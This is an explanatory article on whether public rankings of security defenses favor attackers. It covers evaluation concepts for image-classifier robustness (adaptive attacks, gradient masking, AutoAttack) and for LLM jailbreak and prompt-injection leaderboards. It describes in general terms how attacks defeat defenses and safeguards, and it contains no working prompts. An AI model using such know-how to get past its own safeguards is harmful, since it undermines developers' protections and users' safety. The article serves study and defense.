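# Public leaderboards for security defenses: whether they help attackers more than defenders

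## What a public ranking of defenses measures

A defense leaderboard is a public table that ranks security defenses, or systems together with their defenses, by their scores on a common test. The question is whether such tables help attackers, who can use them to choose targets, more than they help defenders, who may tune their products to the test.

Public rankings exist for several kinds of defense. One is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Another is antivirus software, which laboratories test by exposing several products to the same malicious programs and reporting how many each product caught. Researchers also rank image classifiers, programs that label pictures, by how well they cope with small changes made to a picture to cause a wrong label.

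The newest rankings concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and their safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a developer puts around a model to stop harmful use, such as refusal training and filters. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, and meant to make the model act against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker is working against: the model designer's in a jailbreak, the user's in a prompt injection.

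### The parts of a leaderboard

A defense leaderboard has six parts: the defenses entered, a threat model, a set of attacks, a judge, a score and the published table.

An entry may be a single technique, such as a way of training a classifier, or a finished product with all its maker's filters. Some operators restrict which defenses can enter. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard for image classifiers, excludes designs that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool.

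The threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. For an image classifier, the attacker might have full knowledge of the classifier but be limited in how far they can change any one pixel. Limiting the size of changes makes little sense for malware, where the usual condition is that the altered malware must still do its damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking it. If a defense is claimed to withstand small changes, an attack that beats it with a large one is useful to know about but doesn't disprove the claim.

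A fixed, or static, attack set is a list of attacks that the tester chooses before the test and runs unchanged on every defense. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or adjusts for the particular defense it faces. Researchers distinguish the two differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the report behind a ranking by the research organization FAR.AI, still counts an attack as static if a language model has rewritten it, as long as that model never sees how the target responds. It calls an attack dynamic if it involves a repeated search against the live target. Carlini and colleagues use a broader definition of adaptive attacks, which includes any attack built to get around a defense after studying its design, even if the attacker hasn't yet sent a query.

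Fixed sets are popular mainly because they are cheaper to run, and they also test every entrant on the same cases. Adaptive attacks need a new search for every defense and often for every request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran its adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 cases because the full set would have cost too much.

The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person, a simple rule or another language model. In the formal scheme of *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares the model's answer with the original harmful request rather than the disguised version the model received, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

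Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured success rate as

measured rate = (TPR × true rate) + (FPR × (1 − true rate)),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. They give the case of two systems that both truly give way half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates can still come out at 46% and 60%. That happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, against 90% and 30% on the other. On a leaderboard those two equally safe systems would sit well apart. So a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough; a careful operator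 would report its errors for each system separately.

For language models, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates mostly count goals rather than attempts. Testers work from a list of harmful requests, and some studies try each request once, while others try it many times and count it as a success if any try works. They cite a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries per request and its rival only one. An attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, 160 plain requests with no jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different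 judge, had reported 31% with one answer per request.

Image classifiers are usually scored on robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within set limits. Higher is better, but the measured score is only an upper bound on the true one, because testers can't try every permitted alteration and a better attack can only lower the score.

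A defense's rank describes how it performed under one test. Changing any part of that test changes the score, even though the defense stays the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of a security company, makes the same point about measured harm rates, which depend on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling.

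Once the ranking is public, developers can tune their defenses to its test. This can lead to overfitting, where a defense does well on the test used for tuning but less well on new cases. Even an honest developer who tries twenty changes and keeps those that improve the score will gradually fit the defense to the particular attacks in the test. The standard precaution is a held-out test, which developers cannot tune to because they never see it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps its attack set secret partly for this reason.

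### Average cases and worst cases

An average-case score is the mean result over all the attacks in the test, while a worst-case score is the result against the most damaging attack. The average is the right measure when nobody is choosing what goes wrong, so *RobustBench*, for instance, uses averages to score classifiers on images with naturally occurring corruption.

Security is different because an attacker chooses the inputs. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails one time in a billion with a system that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, and for many purposes it hardly matters. But the failure's rarity doesn't stop an attacker who is looking for it and can repeat it at will once they find it.

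*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) shows that an average score can describe an attacker who would never exist. DEEPSEC was a system for comparing attacks on image classifiers and defenses against them, and it averaged results across attacks and even across threat models. Carlini explains that a score of 60% robustness describes an attacker who picks one of three threat models at random (with probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%), then picks at random among the attacks studied under that model, and then fails 60% of the time. The averaging also led DEEPSEC, in one comparison, to mark as most secure a defense that actual attacks had already shown to be weaker than an available alternative.

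Nobody can directly measure how a defense performs in the worst case. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that worst-case robustness is the strongest guarantee available, because it means no attack within the threat model can break the defense. But a tester can only try known attacks, and even if they all fail, a successful one may still exist. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) concludes that a score against a fixed adversary matters only to the extent that one would expect that adversary to find the failures that exist.

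Kaur calculates how weak the evidence from a clean test result may be. If a system gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and its true harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence at all. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, which a list of similar prompts may not provide, so the real evidence could be even weaker.

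### An invented example of a ranking that reverses

In a hypothetical example, a leaderboard runs 100 listed attacks against two defenses. Defense A stops 99 and Defense B stops 90, so A ranks first. When a tester then lets the attackers adapt their attacks to each defense, A stops them 5% of the time and B stops them 60% of the time.

| Invented figures | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, fixed attack set | 1% | 10% |
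| Attack success rate, attacker may change the attack | 95% | 40% |

A filter that recognized little besides the wording of the listed attacks would produce numbers like A's. B might be a cruder defense that works on a more general principle and that its developer never tuned to the list.

Whether a buyer should prefer A or B depends on who is attacking. If every attacker copies from the list, the published order is correct and A is much the better product. If some share of attempts, *x*, comes from people who adapt, A lets through 1% plus 94% of *x*, and B lets through 10% plus 30% of *x*. The two are equal when *x* is about 14%, so A is better below that share and B is better above it. If the table draws more capable attackers, or gives them what they need to adapt, it can raise *x* above 14% and leave buyers of A with the worse product.

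Even a correct ranking gives only the order of the defenses, not how safe each one is. Defense B isn't safe, because an attacker with a 40% chance of success per attempt and five independent attempts succeeds at least once 92% of the time.

Real leaderboards have shown a milder reordering. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 image-classifier defenses against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and published two rankings from the same results. A defense's score on each attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference model trained against that attack. One ranking used each defense's average score and the other its lowest. The best average was 67.76, while the best worst-case score was 3.30, and every defense did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The top three defenses in the worst-case ranking were fourth, fifth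 and sixth in the average ranking. In a separate experiment, longer training generally raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mostly because of one type of attack that warps the image as if it were elastic.

Replacing the fixed list with an adaptive search doesn't ensure a stronger test, because the search itself may be weak. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated test of prompt-injection defenses, sometimes records a lower attack success rate than a plain static attack does, partly because its rules require a newly written injection and forbid falling back on an existing one that works better. Its developers warn that such a low rate does not guarantee a robust defense.

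### What an operator can release separately

A leaderboard's operator can release or withhold at least six things, and how much the ranking helps attackers depends heavily on which ones the operator releases.

| Item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Scores | See how weak the field is and how far apart the systems are, even with the names removed |
| Names of weak systems | Choose a target, or avoid a supplier |
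| Attack categories | Learn which general kinds of attack tend to work, and so where to look or what to fix |
| The attacks themselves | Run them as they are, or train a defense on them |
| The judge | Check the scoring, or tune a system until the judge passes it |
| The defense's design | Look for flaws in it, or build an adaptive attack against it |

Leaderboard operators already combine disclosure and secrecy in different ways. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published scores but no system names in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues grade each system and publish the judge's scoring rubric and error rates, but withhold the specific attacks and the judge's component models. FAR.AI names the systems and ranks them, promising an order "from least to most secure" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but redacts operational details of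 the attacks that worked.

Leaderboard operators usually have no say over a defense's design. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule that security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep some small thing secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A filter's fixed list of blocked attacks meets those conditions poorly, because anyone who can send the filter inputs can start to work out what it blocks.

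Because an operator cannot take back published material, Maple and colleagues treated each disclosure decision as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected.

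## Three views of what public rankings do

Some people think public rankings of defenses favor attackers. Others think openness favors defenders, and count rankings as a form of openness. A third group thinks the main problem is the fixed list of attacks, and that publishing the results matters much less. Many of these arguments are older than AI leaderboards and come from writing about ciphers, locks and used cars.

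### Rankings favor attackers

This case starts from the attacker's advantage in moving second. A defender has to commit to a defense before putting it into use, and an attacker can then study it, try different attacks and pick whichever works best.

A public leaderboard with a fixed attack set reverses that order. The operator chooses the attacks first, and developers then adjust their defenses to them. A defense can therefore score very well on the leaderboard and still fail against real attackers, who choose their attacks after the defense is in place.

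A formula makes the gap precise. Let *d* be a defense, *A* the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and *S* the fixed set in the test, which lies inside *A*. Write loss(*d*, *a*) for the damage that attack *a* does to defense *d*, such as its attack success rate. Then

max over *S* of loss(*d*, *a*) ≤ max over *A* of loss(*d*, *a*).

The left side is the defense's worst result in the test, and the right side is its worst result against any attack in *A*. The inequality always holds because an attacker who can choose anything in *A* can also choose anything in *S*. Suppose the best attack in *S* works 30% of the time and the best in *A* works 60% of the time. Tuning a filter to the attacks in *S* might lower the left side to 1% and leave the right side at 60%. The defense would then rise in the ranking without giving any more protection against an attacker who was already using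 the better attack.

The formula doesn't determine how big the gap is. A fix for one attack may also stop similar attacks outside the list, and then both sides can fall. But *S* can be a small part of *A*. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of public tests for language models, sorted the attacks in 932 papers into 507 types and looked for them in six benchmarks. None of the six covered any of the 27 types that aim to disrupt a service or any of the 33 in the model-internals category.

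A ranking also saves attackers the work of finding a target. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. It also found that the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models it tested, so an attacker who has read the table can start with the model that is cheapest to jailbreak.

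*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) has an example that suggests why such a hint could matter. Paddy, an attacker, and Brian, a defender, both look for bugs in a program that has a million of them, and each bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing to show up. Paddy has 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian has 10 million hours, and Anderson credits him with 100,000 bugs a year and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. (The rates given imply 10,000 bugs and 1%, which makes Brian's position worse.) Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed. Anderson was writing about software in general, but the example carries over to rankings, because a clue about where to look is more useful to an attacker who has few hours and needs one success than to a defender who has to check everything anyway.

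Finally, nobody can take a ranking back once attackers have read it. Makers of ordinary software can often patch a flaw after it is published. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) accepts that disclosing software flaws often favors defense, but argues that nobody can assume the same of AI research. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defense is possible. Publishing a flaw that has no good fix helps attackers exploit it without enabling defenders to solve it.

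The worry that publicity helps attackers is old. In the nineteenth century A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked two celebrated English locks, Bramah's and Chubb's. George Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* contains the complaint that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", although, according to the same passage, an encyclopedia had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier and fortunately very few people knew. Opponents of rankings could similarly argue that a jailbreak described in an obscure paper does limited harm until somebody puts it in a widely read table.

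### Openness favors defenders

Hobbs disagreed. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which he wrote with George Dodd, replies to people who thought that discussing weak locks in public would teach dishonesty. It argues that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". If a lock is weaker than people believed, honest owners need to know, because thieves will probably be the first to exploit it. The book compares this with a scandal over watered-down milk in London. Some people had feared that the exposure would teach milkmen how to cheat, but the milkmen already knew how, and only the customers learned anything. Nasr and colleagues give a similar reason for publishing their attacks on language-model defenses, arguing that silence would leave people relying on defenses that only look strong.

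Thirty years after the book on locks, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs made a more exact argument about military ciphers. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would use indefinitely:

1. It should be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it.
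3. Its users should be able to remember the key without notes, and to change it whenever they like.
4. It must work by telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use.

The second requirement became known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks or machines, rather than the key. If many officers carry a codebook, the enemy may capture one in any battle, even if nobody turns traitor. If only a few commanders carry it, hardly anyone can send a secret message. Kerckhoffs therefore wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy.

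The principle doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs' article online, points out that designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. Kerckhoffs argued separately for exposing weaknesses. French experts were recommending ciphers for wartime use that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and Kerckhoffs didn't think it disloyal to say so, because foreign enemies could easily exploit the weaknesses. In one story, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer solved it within hours. Kerckhoffs also believed that officers would keep making blunders that gave keys away until they learned to break ciphers themselves.

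Openness may also help buyers, and through them the developers who do good work. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In this example, there are 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers who think their chances are even will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which leaves only lemons for sale, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers notice.

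Anderson thinks that this helps explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson and Moore write that nobody pays developers to strengthen their code, since most users cannot tell good security from bad. A company that does the work anyway has higher costs than its rivals and cannot charge more to cover them. A ranking that buyers trusted would let it charge more. On this view, a public ranking helps attackers find the weakest system, but it also helps customers avoid that system, and there are far more customers than attackers.

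### The fault lies in the fixed test

Critics of fixed tests accept the inequality but point out that it holds whether *S* is public or secret. Hiding the list prevents developers from tuning to it but adds no attacks to it, so a defense can still pass the test and fail against an attack the operator never thought of.

These critics want the test to follow the order in which defenders and attackers act in real life. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner want the adaptive attack to come after the developer has completely specified the defense. If the developer then changes the defense, the attacker gets another turn against the new version.

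Carlini and colleagues explain that the failure of existing attacks against a new defense is poor evidence of robustness. Researchers tuned those attacks against older defenses, and they may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with its strength. One such reason is gradient masking. Many attacks on image classifiers calculate which small changes to a picture would most increase the classifier's error. Some defenses disrupt this calculation, so the attacks fail, but pictures that fool the classifier still exist and an attacker can find them in other ways. Such a defense could rank near the top of a leaderboard that ran only attacks of this kind.

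Carlini and colleagues therefore consider passing a non-adaptive test necessary but of "very limited utility". They also see no justification for testing only against attackers who don't know that the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had once used such attackers to show that some defenses failed even against them. They now regret not making that purpose explicit and ask others not to cite the work to justify such tests.

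The way a tester combines known attacks matters too. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the pictures, but on opposite halves. Let *f* be 1 when the classifier labels the altered picture correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

min over attacks of (mean over pictures of *f*) = 50%,

mean over pictures of (min over attacks of *f*) = 0%.

A tester who scores one attack at a time and reports the worst score gets 50% accuracy. But an attacker can use a different attack on each picture, and then the classifier is always wrong. Both papers recommend counting a picture as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, which gives 0%.

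Good advice can also become a fixed test. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes but warned readers not to follow it mechanically, because a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item.

None of this justifies secrecy. Carlini and colleagues urge developers to release their code and trained models so that other people can attack them properly. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding a group of recent defenses as testing them. Nasr and colleagues extend the argument to language models, where they found that developers had gone back to testing against fixed lists of attacks.

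### Whether the adaptive standard is lopsided

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, objects that researchers judge attacks and defenses by unequal standards. Attack claims "need only be existential", so a paper has to show only that some attack works, perhaps on one version of one model, and the claim holds even if the attack fails on other systems. Defensive claims are "implicitly universal", so readers take a defense paper to mean that no attack works on any model or data, and a single counterexample refutes it. Readers also expect the defense not to slow the system down or make it less useful.

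One of Zhang's examples is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send while training a shared model. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single piece of data, but defenses have to work across broader and more realistic conditions.

Zhang thinks this standard helps make defense research unattractive, and counted papers to show the result. Sixteen reviews of AI security research cited 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The counts are weak evidence of a double standard because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. A review of black-box attacks, meaning attacks without access to a model's inner workings, cited 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, on defenses with mathematical guarantees,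 cited 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviewers represent the field, and leaves open what would correct the imbalance.

Supporters of adaptive testing can reply that attackers have a real advantage because they need only one way in, and a gentler test wouldn't change that. They can add that a developer who finds the test too demanding can state a narrower threat model and so claim less. Carlini, in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* (2020), would rather see researchers do "something incremental, well" than announce breakthroughs that turn out to be wrong.

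Failing the test doesn't make an idea worthless either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues studied the papers and source code behind thirteen defenses, then attacked each defense to find out whether its original evaluation had been adequate. They say they don't regard the underlying techniques as without merit, and that some versions may well improve robustness.

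A few developers can avoid the endless search for counterexamples by proving that a defense works. But Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs usually cover only a specific set of examples. The best unproven defenses also often have far higher estimated robustness than the proven ones.

The reply is convincing about defenses, but it doesn't address Zhang's complaint about attacks. If researchers demonstrate attacks under unrealistically easy conditions, the remedy is to demand more of attack papers without demanding less of defenses. Adaptive testing also makes defenses harder to rank. When each defense faces its own attacker, its score depends partly on that attacker's skill and effort, so a defense could rank first because its attacker performed poorly.

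### Four points that divide the views

People who fear rankings and people who distrust fixed tests both expect defenses to overfit to published attacks, so that scores on the list improve faster than real security. Hiding the list might satisfy the first group but not the second. Supporters of openness can concede some overfitting if most fixes also work against new attacks, or if outsiders quickly expose the ones that don't. The most direct evidence comes from testing the same defense on published attacks and then on attacks its developer hasn't seen.

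**Whether attackers learn anything new from publication.** Hobbs and Dodd claimed that rogues already knew everything, while the passage in Price's treatise assumes that some lock-pickers had not seen the encyclopedia. Both could be right about different people. A skilled attacker may learn nothing from a ranking that shows a beginner exactly which product to try. Shevlane and Dafoe include whether attackers would discover the information on their own among the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders. Changes in attackers' targets or methods after a publication would be better evidence than general claims about what criminals know.

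**Whether secrecy helps.** Kerckhoffs' principle concerns the design of a defense, not a tester's list of attacks. Maple and colleagues withhold their list partly to limit the spread of usable attacks, whereas cryptographers invite the public to attack proposed ciphers. A tester can replace a leaked list, as an army can replace a key, but new attacks take time to collect, and Kerckhoffs warned that armies shouldn't count on being able to change keys in the middle of a long campaign. Anderson argues in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under reasonable assumptions, making attacks easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. If he is right, secrecy matters only where those assumptions fail, for instance where defenders can't fix what they find.

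**Whether rankings make defenders improve.** FAR.AI publishes its ranking partly to hold developers to account. Under the lemons argument, this should work if buyers respond to the ranking, provided that sellers know how good their products are. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. If so, a ranking could inform or mislead sellers as well as buyers, depending on how good it is.

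The ranking may also need to be very accurate. Suppose a test in Anderson's car market correctly labels 90% of the good cars and 90% of the lemons. A car labeled "good" is then worth $2,800 on average, so an owner who won't take less than $3,000 for a good car still won't sell. Even with the test, good cars sell only if their owners will accept somewhat less than the cars are worth to buyers.

Much also depends on who pays for the testing. Anderson contrasts the Orange Book, under which the US government evaluated products it would rely on itself, with later schemes in which the seller paid. Sellers then had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. According to Anderson and Moore, some evaluation schemes have been so badly run that approved products were less secure than products picked at random.

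## Whether image-classifier defenses overfit to known attacks

Image-classifier defenses are a good place to look for overfitting, because researchers have spent years attacking one another's defenses and publishing the scores before and after each attack.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a classifier label it wrongly. Let *x* be a picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and *δ* the change. Under the most common threat model, the attacker succeeds if

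*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*,

where *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*-th number in the picture and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any of them. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Its color values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit is 8.

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up to 8 steps either way, the picture has as many as 17<sup>3,072</sup> versions, which is too many to check. Testers instead run an attack and count a picture as safe if the attack fails. Another attack might succeed, so the measured score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

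Testing a classifier against attacks gives an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. One classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard has both. Its accuracy is 32.64% under the attacks tried, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Most defenses have only the upper bound, so the way to look for overfitting is to try a new attack and see how far the score falls.

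### Three rounds of broken defenses

By 2017 many researchers had turned from trying to label adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was there. Attackers who knew the detector fully could evade all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

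Some of the detectors had learned to recognize particular attacks or particular pictures. One detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it. The best version they could train caught 81% of those examples and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector worked on a set of handwritten digits because the borders of those pictures are almost always blank and typical attacks left faint marks there, but this difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

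*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined the defenses accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left out two with proofs and one meant to stop only attackers without access to the classifier. Seven of the remaining nine relied on depriving the attacker of useful gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially. One defense randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used an attack that accounted for the randomness, and it reduced accuracy to zero.

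Developers responded by testing more carefully. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses tested against an adaptive attack in their own papers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they chose, using only well-known tools. Most were no more robust than an undefended classifier. The developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

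One reason for the failures was that developers often reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out how to change it for the new one, so they were testing against a fixed attack.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined, but they chose each one to illustrate a different idea, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. They did report every defense they chose. Not every failure was due to overfitting. In one paper, the developers' attack code left out a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues also didn't believe that any deployed system relied on these defenses, so their results are much better evidence of misleading scores than of harm to users.

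### How a defense can pass without being robust

When image-classifier defenses overfit to known attacks, the usual reason is gradient masking. The gradient shows which small change to an image would increase the classifier's error fastest. A defense that distorts the gradient can stop most standard attacks, even though small changes that fool the classifier still exist.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that rescaling a classifier's scores can make an attack fail without making the classifier any harder to fool. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any picture. But it pushes the classifier's confidence so close to 100% that the computer may round the gradient to zero, and the attack needs the gradient to find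 a direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published defense with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement from the same attack.

Other designs break the gradient on purpose. A defense called k-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the classifier, which makes the output jump when the picture changes even slightly. Its developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% with an attack that averaged out the jumps. They generalize the problem in an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which states that for any attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust.

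The warning signs of such failures can also become a fixed test. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs, one of which is that an attack works better without access to the classifier's internals than with it. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, and argue that they are not sufficient.

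### What adversarial training achieved

One approach survived all this. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. In symbols, it looks for the settings *θ* that

minimize the average over pictures of [max over permitted *δ* of loss(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)],

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the trainer solves it approximately by running an attack. So the method tries to remove harmful changes, where k-winners-take-all only made them harder to find.

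Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for the best-known version of adversarial training and could not disprove its developers' claims. RobustBench now lists that method at 44.04%, so stronger attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by only about three points.

Combining adversarial training with other defenses often made classifiers less robust. One 2018 defense converted each color value into a string of ones and zeros, and its developers reported 80% robust accuracy when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the classifier had trained against a weak attack and failed against a stronger one. Adversarial training also overfits to the way the size of a change is measured, giving only limited protection when the attacker uses a different measure.

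### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein thought that written guidelines weren't enough, because even researchers who tried to follow them got the evaluation wrong. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a measure of error that stays the same when the classifier's scores are all multiplied by a constant. Another looks for the smallest change to the image that alters its label. The last, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

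Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks not tailored to these defenses, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. So a good part of the earlier overestimation came from weak attacks, and a stronger fixed set of attacks was enough to expose it.

AutoAttack doesn't expose every weakness. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues point to four defenses that both teams examined. AutoAttack succeeded only partially against two of them, while tailored attacks broke both completely. It also can't be used directly on detectors.

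RobustBench ranks classifiers with AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues tried to design the leaderboard around these weaknesses. They exclude three kinds of defense:

- Classifiers with zero gradients, because gradient attacks can't work on them and the alternatives are either weaker or need tailoring by hand.
- Classifiers that behave randomly, because the same picture may get different labels on different runs, which makes attacks less reliable and changes what robust accuracy means.
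- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem every time they label a picture, because the gradient is then very difficult or expensive to compute.

The exclusions prevent even good defenses of these kinds from being ranked. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the restrictions if somebody develops a reliable standard test.

AutoAttack also displays a warning when its result looks unreliable. An attack with access to the classifier's internals should do at least as well as one without it, so the warning appears if Square Attack, which lacks that access, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The idea came from a version of the k-winners-take-all defense with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and a more thorough run of Square Attack lowered that to 7.40%.

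Croce and colleagues worry that developers will overadapt to AutoAttack, the standard test on their leaderboard, RobustBench. Their main precaution is to invite outsiders to attack the listed classifiers in other ways. If an attack does better than AutoAttack, its result goes into a separate "best known" column. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few. RobustBench therefore tests every entry with AutoAttack first and uses outside attacks to correct the results.

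### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench listed 98 defenses, none newer than 2024. The top defense had 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the 2018 version of adversarial training and zero for a classifier with no defense. Defenses have improved substantially, but the best classifier still gets more than a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack.

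The two score columns give a rough measure of overfitting to AutoAttack. Another attack has beaten AutoAttack on 16 of the 98 defenses. The difference is less than 0.4 points in 12 cases and ranges from 2.2 to 11.1 in the other four. One of the four is the k-winners-take-all entry, and the other three each add a component to an existing adversarially trained classifier. The table for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, has one more case of this kind.

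| Added component | Original classifier, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 entry | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

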